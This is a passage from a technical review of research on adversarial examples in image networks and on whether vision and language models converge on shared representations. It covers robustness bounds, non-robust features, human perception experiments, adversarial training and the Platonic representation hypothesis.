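A network may also be too small to fit its data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered n training examples with noisy labels and d-dimensional inputs of length about 1. They proved that if a model with p parameters fits the examples more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at least

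√(nd/p)

About n parameters can be enough to fit n labels, but a smooth fit needs about nd, where d is the number of input dimensions. The theorem assumes that the inputs are spread out in all d dimensions, like points on a sphere, and that the parameters are not extremely large.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. If the theorem's assumptions held for these images, the Lipschitz constant would be at least about 10 for a model with 1.5 million parameters and at least about 55 for one with 50,000. With a constant of 55, changing an image by less than 2% of its length could change the output by 1. Real images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent directions, so a smooth model may need fewer parameters than this calculation suggests.

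The bound applies whichever optimiser or loss finds the fit. It establishes when a smooth fit is impossible, but not that training a larger network will find one. Size alone does not make a network smooth. For inputs scaled to length 1, random ReLU networks have a slope of about √d, even when they are made wider. This is also the bound's value when p = n.

Bartlett and colleagues also point out that a function can have a large Lipschitz constant because it is steep between just one pair of inputs, which could be far from any real image. The bound therefore cannot explain why adversarial examples exist near almost every image, or why they are so easy to find.

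### The images that a network is sure about

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines all the images a network assigns to a class, instead of the slope around one image. It defines a class's *perceptual manifold* as the set of possible images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9.

To sample from this set, they start with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust its pixels to raise the probability of the class, stopping once it passes 0.9. They then measure how many dimensions the samples occupy. If λ₁ to λ_D are the variances of the samples along their principal components, the *participation ratio* is

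(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The ratio is 3 when there are three equal variances and no others, and about 1.5 when the variances are 4 and 1. A second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which are almost equal in a space with many dimensions. With a limited number of samples, this second measure gives only a lower bound for the networks' sets.

| Images | Possible dimensions | Participation ratio, network's set | Participation ratio, photographs |
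| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, standard network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ImageNet, standard network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images of scenes | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| CIFAR-10, most robust networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |

The second measure is also much higher for the standard CIFAR-10 network (at least 500) than for photographs (about 20). Salvatore and colleagues call this gap *exponential misalignment*, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. The gap is not limited to networks trained on class labels, since it also appears in CLIP, which learned from images and captions with a contrastive loss. In CLIP, the set for a string of random letters had as many dimensions as the set for "a photo of a bedroom".

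They argue that high dimension causes adversarial examples, because a set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image. In a simplified model, the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random among images with D pixel values. The squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's average radius. With D = 3,072, the first term falls from 509 when d = 20 to 2 when d = 3,060.

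In 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those that resisted attacks better had sets with fewer dimensions, and random images lay further from those sets. Samples are shown for four of the networks, the most robust of which classified 71% of test images correctly under attack. Its samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and those three sets had participation ratios between 80 and 140. Nearly all the other samples looked like noise.

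### What the dimension measures

These results show that standard networks confidently assign noise-like images to classes. The comparison with people is weaker, because the "human" figure comes from photographs of each class, not from people's responses. People also recognise a cat in a drawing, or in a photograph with faint noise on every pixel, but the figure of 10 dimensions doesn't include such images. Photographs that a network confidently and correctly classifies as cats would also have a participation ratio of about 10. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to collect people's judgements of the same range of images that they search when testing the network.

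The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread out across directions, not the dimension of the set in the ordinary geometric sense. The set of images with a probability above 0.9 has all 3,072 geometric dimensions for every network, robust or not, because the network's confidence changes continuously with the pixels. Any image in the set is therefore surrounded by others in every direction.

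The spread depends on where the search begins. Random noise has a participation ratio of nearly 3,072 before the search changes it. If a network is very sensitive, a tiny adjustment raises the probability to 0.9 and the samples keep almost all of the noise's spread, whereas for a robust network the search has to change the images much more. Dimension and vulnerability would then be correlated even if neither caused the other, because both depend on how much an image has to change before the network's answer changes. Starting the search from different kinds of image would help test this.

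### Maxwell's claim under each meaning

Maxwell's claim holds up best for sensitivity. Standard networks give different answers after tiny, well-chosen changes to the input that people barely notice, and the best defences have reduced this weakness without removing it. But this sensitivity only describes adversarial examples and does not explain them, because an adversarial example is itself a small change in input that causes a large change in output. The explanation has to come from something else, such as the way small changes add up across many pixels.

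There is little support for the claim that human perception has lower curvature than neural networks. Sensitive networks can be almost linear, and straight paths through pixel space become curved in human perception. Even if low curvature did protect people from being fooled, making a network more linear would not be enough by itself to protect it, because a small change in input can still cause a large change in the output of a steep linear function.

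Networks have a clear bias towards smoothness when it is measured by frequency. People seem to have one too, but the experiments on curves and on sine waves used different tasks, so their results cannot show whose bias is stronger.

High sensitivity can have causes other than a weak preference for smooth functions. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a forum post about Wentworth's idea, describes a result from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) about fragile features, which small changes can reverse and people don't find meaningful. Networks trained on images processed to contain only these features still classified ordinary test images well. The features predict the label, so an ordinary loss rewards a network for using them. On this account, networks and people differ in which features they use, and a learner with a strong bias towards smoothness might still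 use fragile ones if the loss rewarded this enough.

Salvatore and colleagues object that robust networks do more than ignore particular features, because the whole set of images they assign to a class becomes more compact. This does not refute the account, because a network that stopped relying on fragile features would need larger changes to a noise image before it became confident about it, and that alone would make its samples occupy fewer dimensions.

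## Experiments that put people and networks to the same visual tests

Networks may be more sensitive than people to tiny changes in an image because they have a weaker bias towards smoothness, or because they use different features. The difference may also come partly from the tests. An attacker can calculate which changes will most affect a network, but nobody can do this for a human brain, so people are usually tested on images designed to fool networks.

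### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested the idea that networks use real but fragile features. For a label y of +1 or −1, they call a feature f *useful* if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

A useful feature is *robust* if the correlation stays positive against an attacker who can add any allowed change δ to each input:

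E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A *non-robust feature* meets the first condition but not the second.

For example, suppose one input value equals y, and each of 10,000 others equals 0.01y plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each noisy value has the same sign as y only 54% of the time. But the noise in their average is only about 0.001, so the average almost always has the right sign. An attacker who can change every value by 0.02 can reverse the average's sign by moving it from 0.01y to −0.01y, but can only move the first value from y to 0.98y. The average is therefore a non-robust feature, and the first value is a robust one.

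To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled the image as that class. The changes were small. Spread evenly over an image, they would shift each pixel value by about 0.9% of its range. A dog relabelled "cat", for example, still looked like a dog to a person. The researchers trained new networks on these apparently mislabelled images and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. They did the same with a reduced version of ImageNet.

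| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, with new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The fixed rule gave every altered image from one class the label of the same other class. If every altered dog had the label "horse", a network that relied on visible content would label ordinary dogs as horses and score close to zero. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10, so an accuracy of 43.7% means the invisible changes carried information about the classes.

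Ilyas and colleagues argued that useful non-robust features also explain why an image that fools one network often fools others, since networks trained separately on similar data tend to learn the same features. In a test of five architectures, those that learned most from the fixed-rule images were also fooled most often by attacks designed for the original network. If this account is right, different networks can learn the same abstractions even when people don't use them.

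### Features, bugs and shortcuts

An attack might also add weak robust features to an image. With random labels, even a slight change towards a cat's visible features would correlate with the label "cat", and a network could learn from it. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear classifier on provably robust features. Its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images was 23.5% after training on the random-label images, but only 6.8% after training on the fixed-rule images. Leakage therefore explains part of the random-label result but not the fixed-rule one.

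Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features at all. To fool a network f into giving the class t for an image of class y, he minimised

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where f₁ to f₁₀ are other networks trained for the same task. The second term keeps those networks correct, which discourages changes that any good classifier would treat as evidence for t. These attacks fooled their target 99.3% of the time but a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for ordinary attacks of the same size. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them, the new network reached only 2.8% on correctly labelled test images. It had learned the visible content with the wrong labels.

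He also built a task without any fragile features, in which a network must tell nearly black images from nearly white ones and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A ResNet18 was also robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, changes of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to learn a function that changes steeply between similar images, and in this case that steepness caused the fragility. Stopping training earlier would have prevented it.

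Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They had claimed that fixing the bugs that cause the others would not be enough, because the useful features would remain.

The loss also affects how useful these features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a standard and a robust classifier to construct images with mainly non-robust or mainly robust features. They trained networks on each set with four methods: ordinary classification, a contrastive loss, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They measured how well a linear classifier could read the class from each network's representation, as a fraction of the result with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest fraction across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Attacks designed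 for one training method also rarely worked on networks trained with another.

Li and colleagues therefore describe non-robust features as shortcuts specific to a training method. The findings are evidence that the loss helps determine which patterns a network uses among those people can't see, but they don't show that other losses avoid such patterns. The non-robust images came from an ordinary classifier, so the test favored ordinary classification, and networks trained in other ways may have fragile features of their own. CLIP, for instance, is also vulnerable to adversarial examples.

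### Adversarial images that affect people

People are somewhat sensitive to these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which labels a computer had given them. For most of the images, they guessed correctly at rates well above chance. This does not mean that they mistook the objects themselves, because they were asked to predict the computer's answer.

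In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested how people classify images altered to fool neural networks. People saw each image for only about 60 to 70 milliseconds. The researchers calculated the changes using several networks with an input stage that imitated the retina, and limited them to 32 of the 255 brightness levels. People made more mistakes on these images than when the same changes were turned upside down before being added, so the pattern of the changes mattered, not just their size.

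Adversarial changes to an image can influence people's judgements even when they have unlimited time to look. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed people two altered versions of one photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly but reliably more than half the time, even when no brightness value had changed by more than 2 levels. The effect was far too small to make anyone mistake a photograph of a vase for one of a cat.

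Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) produced much larger effects in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, as the forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts. They altered images to fool networks that had already been trained to resist attacks. The same changes also altered how people categorised the images after seeing them for up to 0.8 seconds. The changes had Euclidean lengths of up to 30, in images with 224 × 224 pixels and three colour channels. Spread evenly, a change of length 30 shifts each colour value in each pixel by about 8% of its range. Typical ImageNet photographs differ from each other by about 130. Random changes of length 30 had no effect on people's judgements.

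An attack of length 3 reduces a standard ImageNet network's accuracy to almost zero, so people still seem much more robust. But Gaziv and colleagues had to use networks as a substitute for the brain to design their attacks on people, and a direct attack on human vision might need much smaller changes. Their result therefore sets an upper limit on how robust people are, and the difference from networks could be smaller than it looks.

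### Texture and shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) tested people and networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the shape about 96% of the time, while standard convolutional networks mostly chose the texture. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) repeated the test with three standard convolutional networks, which chose the shape between 22% and 26% of the time.

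These percentages leave out every answer that matched neither object. In Chen and colleagues' test, only 669 to 877 of the 1,200 images counted, depending on the network. The percentages therefore measure which of two conflicting cues a network follows when its answer matches one of them, but not how well it can use either cue alone.

Much of the original gap has since closed. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reported that its largest model chose the shape 87% of the time. That model differed from the earlier networks in size, architecture and training data, so the result does not establish which of these was responsible.

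In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original interpretation. They suppressed shape, texture or colour in an image, instead of making these cues compete, and measured how much accuracy fell for people and networks. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, rather than texture. Newer architectures and training methods reduced this reliance.

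Their interpretation also fits a result that Chen and colleagues took as evidence of texture bias. Chen and colleagues took photographs that a standard ResNet-50 had classified correctly, cut each one into squares, and shuffled the squares. The network still classified 58% of the photographs correctly. Shuffling destroys an animal's outline but preserves texture and the small shapes within each square. The difference between people and these networks may therefore have more to do with how they combine parts into a whole than with a preference for texture over shape.

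### A loss for the worst nearby input

*Adversarial training* extends the worst-case loss for linear classifiers to any network:

minimise over w: E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(w, x + δ, y)]

Before each update, the training algorithm searches for a change δ to the image that raises the loss. It usually does this in several small steps, shortening δ whenever it becomes longer than ε. The optimiser then adjusts the weights w to lower the loss on the altered image. The original photographs, architecture and optimiser can all stay the same, so the method is a fairly clean test of the effect of changing the loss.

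Ilyas and colleagues worked out its effect for two classes whose inputs have normal distributions with means μ and −μ. The best ordinary classifier divides each coordinate of μ by its variance to get the weight. They proved that, for small attacks, adversarial training replaces a variance v by approximately

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

where λ gets smaller as the attack gets stronger. This raises small variances by the largest factor, so the classifier relies less on features that vary little.

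Suppose μ = (1, 0.1) and the variances are 1 and 0.01. Both coordinates are equally informative, because each mean is one standard deviation from zero, but a much smaller change can reverse the second. The ordinary weights are (1, 10). With λ = 10, the new variances are about 1.19 and 0.14, and the weights become about (0.84, 0.73). Because the classifier now relies less on the second coordinate, the shortest change that flips the classification of an input at μ grows from 0.20 to 0.82, but the classifier also loses useful information, and its accuracy on unaltered inputs falls from 92% to 86%.

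The same trade-off appears in trained networks. In Chen and colleagues' 2020 experiments, adversarial training with ε = 3 raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 0.35% to 36.1%, but lowered its ordinary ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 57.9%. It also raised the share of shape choices from 22% to 70%. Accuracy rose from 4% to 22% on black silhouettes of objects that both networks had originally recognised, but fell from 58% to 34% on shuffled squares.

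The drop in accuracy depends on how the altered images enter the loss. Chen and colleagues tested networks trained with AdvProp, which mixes original and altered images, and found ordinary accuracy of about 77%, slightly higher than with standard training. But these networks chose the shape only 32% to 37% of the time. In these comparisons, the networks that shifted most towards human choices also lost the most accuracy.

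Adversarial training also made the filters in AlexNet and GoogLeNet smoother, meaning that neighbouring weights differed less. In ResNet-50, the average difference rose slightly, from 18.4 to 20.0, even though its shape choices changed the most. Smoother filters may help block noise, but they do not seem necessary for a shift from texture to shape.

### Fewer features in the same space

One possible mechanism for adversarial vulnerability is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions overlap, so an attacker can activate one feature by slightly changing many others. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied this in a small network that compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstructed them. The network became more vulnerable to attack as they increased superposition,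 and adversarial training reduced superposition.

The researchers could not measure superposition directly in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a network's activations from a few features at a time. The autoencoders did better on adversarially trained networks, as expected if those networks had less superposition. But the activations could also have become simpler for some other reason.

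In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) examined which features adversarial training removes from the same kind of small network. He made 30 features strong, with values up to 6, and 70 weak, with values up to 0.2. Adversarial training removed all 70 weak features and none of the strong ones at all four levels of sparsity he tested. Ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of these levels.

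The result illustrates how a loss can select an abstraction, though the set-up made it almost inevitable. The attacks had a length of roughly 1, which was 10% of the average input's length and five times the largest value of a weak feature, so an attacker could erase or fake any weak feature. Useful features in photographs do not divide as neatly into strong and weak, and *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features are entangled with robust ones.

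### Images that a network cannot tell apart

Researchers can also reverse the search for adversarial examples by using *model metamers*, which are images that a network responds to in the same way, and testing whether people also see them as the same.

In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2023), Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues adjusted random noise until its representation in a network's last hidden layer nearly matched that of a target image. They then asked people whether the result looked more like the target or the original noise. The table gives the percentage of results that people matched to the target and each network's accuracy. Attacks had a maximum length of 1 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet.

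| Network | Training | Matched to target (%) | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 0.2 | 94.9 | 0 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 96.0 | 80.8 | 50.9 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 0.2 | 93.6 | 0 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 38.8 | 79.8 | 48.4 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Standard | 5.3 | 76.1 | 0 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Adversarial | 99.5 | 62.8 | 38.8 |
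| VGG16, ImageNet | Standard | 0 | 73.4 | 0.2 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | Adversarial | 95.5 | 56.8 | 34.5 |

With standard training, an image could still look like noise to people while the network represented it in nearly the same way as a photograph. Adversarial training mostly removed this mismatch. But on CIFAR-10, ResNet18 and VGG16 were similarly accurate under attack and agreed with people to very different degrees. Agreement therefore depends on architecture as well as robustness, although VGG16 did well on ImageNet.

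Nanda and colleagues also varied other parts of training, and judged the results with an automated measure of visual similarity instead of people. Stronger ordinary alterations, such as blurring and changing colours, did not help standard classifiers. In the early and middle stages of training, combining a contrastive loss with both these alterations and adversarial ones gave the best results, ahead of the best adversarially trained classifier.

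Agreement also depends on which matching images researchers look for. When Nanda and colleagues searched for images that the network represented like the target but that looked as different from it as possible, agreement fell to between 0% and 14% for every network. This suggests that even robust networks treat many visibly different images as the same. However, the researchers used the same automated measure to guide the search and to score the results. That measure is based on neural networks, so the search may have exploited its errors, and people might have given higher scores.

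Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) extended this kind of test to hearing in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. People often could not recognise metamers from the late layers of either image or sound networks. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable to people but did not remove the difference between people and networks. Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too. Each network therefore ignored some distinctions that people and other networks did not, which is evidence that even networks do not fully converge with one another. By contrast, adversarial examples that transfer between networks reveal fragile features that many networks share.

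### What a change of loss leaves open

Adversarial training raised ResNet-50's rate of shape choices from 22% to 70%, closing about two-thirds of the gap with people, who chose shape 96% of the time. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under small attacks. They estimated that people would reach only about 90% on such images, because some attacks change an image so much that it no longer clearly shows its original class. By that estimate, the network trails people by about 16 percentage points, rather than the 26 that separate it from a perfect score.

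Besides the loss, that network benefited from large amounts of synthetic training data and computing power. Its designers predicted that further scaling would bring only slow gains. Even the most robust networks in Salvatore and colleagues' tests remained far from human perception.

Changing how a network samples images can also make it more robust to adversarial attacks, without adversarial training. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that samples each image densely around a chosen point and more sparsely further away, as the retina does, and averages its answers from five such points. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 62.9%, compared with 61.3% for a network that averaged over five ordinary crops. This method and a related one that viewed the image at several scales improved accuracy under attack by up to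 about 30 percentage points when no pixel changed by more than 2% of its range. Neither made a significant difference against larger changes. Vuyyuru and colleagues did not compare their networks with people, so the results are evidence that architecture affects robustness, but not that it produces human abstractions.

Adversarial training also requires someone to decide in advance which changes should not matter. The usual choice, any change shorter than ε, is a crude approximation to human judgement. It treats a faint pattern across the whole image and the removal of a small but important detail as equally irrelevant if they have the same length. One commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argued that the method does not fix the underlying problem, because networks can remain vulnerable to kinds of attack they did not train on. The closer agreement with people is good evidence that the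 loss can select more human-like features, but weaker evidence that networks would find them without human guidance, because the loss already contains a human assumption about which differences matter.

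## Comparisons of existing pretrained models

Developers have released many pretrained models that differ in loss, data, size and architecture. Comparing their representations takes little compute, and the models are often much larger than those in controlled experiments. But the developers did not choose these differences to isolate a cause.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks with different objectives, data and modalities (such as images or text) are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. The idea resembles Wentworth's convergence claim, but it also predicts that better models should be more alike, which researchers can check on existing models.

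"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models: 17 vision transformers trained with various losses, 60 ResNets trained with contrastive losses, and one untrained ResNet. Models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks also agreed more with each other about which images were nearest neighbours. The choice of models could explain part of this pattern, because the ResNets were trained on dozens of different datasets, some of them synthetic. The weaker models may therefore have differed from each other mainly because of their data.

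Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. They gave the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models, then found each item's ten nearest neighbours in both. They measured how much these sets of neighbours overlapped (mKNN) for every pairing of a layer in one model with a layer in the other, and reported the highest value. This value rose roughly linearly with the language model's ability to predict text.

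The highest overlap was about 0.16, meaning that an image and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. CLIP, which had learned from captions, agreed best with the language models. Fine-tuning CLIP to classify ImageNet photographs lowered its agreement, but fine-tuning changed the training data as well as the loss.

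### Why images and text might agree

Huh and colleagues support the hypothesis with an idealised model. The world is a sequence of events, and a contrastive learner has to tell observations that occur close together in time from randomly paired ones. At the minimum of its loss, the dot product of two representations is

f(a)·f(b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ) + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If dogs and leads occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm is about 2.3. If every event has exactly one image and exactly one description, it makes no difference whether one counts images or descriptions. An image learner and a text learner therefore end up with the same dot products.

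Real images and captions are not interchangeable in this way. A caption cannot fully convey a solar eclipse, and it is hard to photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech". The argument also depends on the loss, since the spectral contrastive loss leads to different distances even with perfect data.

A small test on colours fits the argument. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in CIFAR-10 images, and then by their representations in language models. Both arrangements roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive colour differences. This is one of the few results that directly compare vision, language and human perception, but the language part covers only 20 colour words.

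Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence:

- *Capacity.* If there is a best representation for a given objective, larger models are more likely to be able to express it, so they should find the same one.
- *Many tasks.* Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options.
- *Simplicity bias.* Deep networks prefer simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest that larger networks do so more strongly.

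We cannot separate these causes using the observed trend, because larger models usually also learn from more data and do better on more tasks. Greater capacity and more tasks would still leave the gauge free. If simplicity bias drives convergence, models trained with Muon might converge less, since Muon lacks this bias in small networks.

### Agreement by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common.

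One reason is width. With many dimensions and few inputs, unrelated representations correlate by accident. If one shuffles the captions so that each image has a random partner, the average CKA is

√(P_A P_B) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of inputs and P_A and P_B are the participation ratios of the two representations, which measure how many directions they effectively use. With 1,024 inputs, the average is about 0.05 if both ratios are 50 and 0.20 if both are 200. Neighbour overlap doesn't have this problem, because its chance level is k/(n − 1) at any width.

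The other reason is depth. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model have 288 pairs of layers to compare. If the second model had 48 layers, there would be 576 pairs, and the highest of 576 chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of 288.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the pairs many times and recomputing the highest score over all layers each time. They take the score c that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed, and convert an observed score s into

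(s − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if s is below c. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on Huh and colleagues' 1,024 images. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85.

A version of CKA that counts only close pairs showed no agreement after the correction. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. However, some of the global trend remained, with a correlation of 0.45.

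### Larger test sets

With only 1,024 images, two models may share nearest neighbours because the set contains no closer matches. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by enlarging the pool of candidate neighbours. The overlap between the 10 nearest neighbours in DINOv2, a vision model, and those in OpenLLaMA, a language model, fell from 0.135 with 1,024 image–caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million.

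In a larger pool, both models find better neighbours, but often different ones. For a photograph of a car, the vision model might find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. The overlap stayed stable when k, the number of neighbours compared, was kept at 1% of the pool, but with 15 million pairs this means comparing sets of 150,000 neighbours. Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text share only coarse structure.

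In the larger pools, the overlap between pairs of models with the same modality remained between 0.35 and 0.62. One of these pairs was DINOv2 and CLIP's image network, which have different losses and training data. Models with different losses can therefore agree in fine detail, at least when both take images as input.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether more capable language models had continued to agree more with DINOv2 since 2024. Among recent models, those that scored higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge did not agree more with DINOv2. The trend partly continued for two measures of ability closer to text prediction.

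Poor captions do not seem to explain the whole gap. On ImageNet, Koepke and colleagues used generated captions of up to 500 words, and agreement stopped improving at between 100 and 250 words. They measured it with *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), the rank correlation between two models' lists of distances. They then divided the agreement between vision and language models by the agreement between vision models:

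| What the score compares | Share of vision models' agreement |
| --- | --- |
| CKA, all images | 83–92% |
| RSA, class averages | about 84% |
| RSA, images within a class | 77–85% |
| RSA, all images | 51–58% |

These figures complicate the conclusion that only coarse structure is shared. Relative to the agreement among vision models, agreement within classes was almost as high as agreement between class averages, while agreement on the full ordering of distances was much lower than either.

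Real data also rarely pair each image with exactly one caption. When Koepke and colleagues added several captions per image, or several images per caption, neighbour overlap fell. They treat this as a flaw in the measure, because near-copies crowding one modality change the neighbours even if the models stay the same.

### Trees and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. Gröger and colleagues' results could therefore reflect either difference.

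To separate the two, they introduced a global measure that ignores distances. A *minimum spanning tree* joins all n inputs with n − 1 links of the smallest possible total length. Their measure is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. After Gröger and colleagues' correction, it rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did. Across the 204 pairs, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968, and You and colleagues conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

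They then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that falls as the two models disagree about its length:

exp(−|log(d_A/d_B)| / τ)

Here d_A and d_B are the lengths in the two models, with both models' distances on a common scale, and τ sets the tolerance. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and almost zero for τ = 0.01. The table shows how much of the original agreement remained.

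| Tolerance τ | Neighbour overlap | Tree overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter test is bound to lower the scores, so this decline alone is weak evidence about convergence. The trend with model size also flattened, which is better evidence. You et al. found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and text models. But the lengths did not differ wildly. If every shared neighbour were mismatched by the same factor, keeping 85.6% at τ = 1 would correspond to a difference of about 17%.

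### Criteria of different strength

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies reach different conclusions partly because they ask for different kinds of agreement. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that meets it also meets the other. For exact agreement, with no tied distances, the main criteria run from strongest to weakest:

- All distances agree.
- All distances agree after rescaling, which gives a CKA of 1.
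- The order of all distances agrees.
- Each input ranks the others in the same order.
- Each input has the same k nearest neighbours.

The order of all distances determines the spanning tree, but each input's ranking of the others does not. Building the tree means comparing distances between pairs with no input in common, such as cat to dog and car to lorry, while a ranking only compares distances from one input. Two models can therefore have the same neighbours but different trees, or the reverse.

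The idealised Platonic hypothesis is that models agree at the top of this ordering, but Huh and colleagues' main evidence comes from the bottom. Two models can agree on the order of all distances and still have a CKA below 1, as in Shi and colleagues' theorem on contrastive losses. A low CKA is therefore compatible with high neighbour overlap.

The ordering is less helpful for real models because their agreement is far from exact, and partial agreement on a strong criterion guarantees little about a weaker one. Exact agreement on CKA would guarantee exact agreement on neighbours, but Koepke and colleagues found CKA close to the level of vision models while fine neighbour overlap nearly disappeared.

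A simple stretching of distances also doesn't explain the gap between vision and language. Shi and colleagues fitted one model's squared distances to the other's, first with a straight line and then with a curve that could take any increasing shape. For the median pair of models, the curve removed at most about 0.1% more of the discrepancy than the line did. The models mostly differed in which pairs of inputs were closer together, not just in how the distances were scaled.

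### Reanalysing the overlaps

Shi and colleagues repeated the test on larger sets of photographs and captions from the COCO dataset. As the set grew from 256 to 16,384 images, the median overlap between vision and language models at k = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 4% of the smaller set but the closest 0.06% of the larger one. The score therefore depends on much finer distinctions in the larger set, where a small difference in position can change which inputs are nearest.

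When k was the same fraction of the set, the median overlaps for k = 100 were within 4% of those for k = 10. Researchers can therefore compare scores from sets of different sizes if they keep this fraction fixed.

Chance agreement falls faster than the overlap between the smaller set and the larger one, so the score goes from about 2.3 times its chance level to about 14 times. The models therefore still share some fine structure, but very little in absolute terms.

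A finer test lowers the score only if the models disagree about fine distinctions, as vision and language models do, so the change of scale does not make Koepke and colleagues' finding an artefact. Overlap hardly changed as the set grew for pairs of Pythia-410M language models that differed only in their random seed. Pairs of vision models fell between these and the vision-language pairs.

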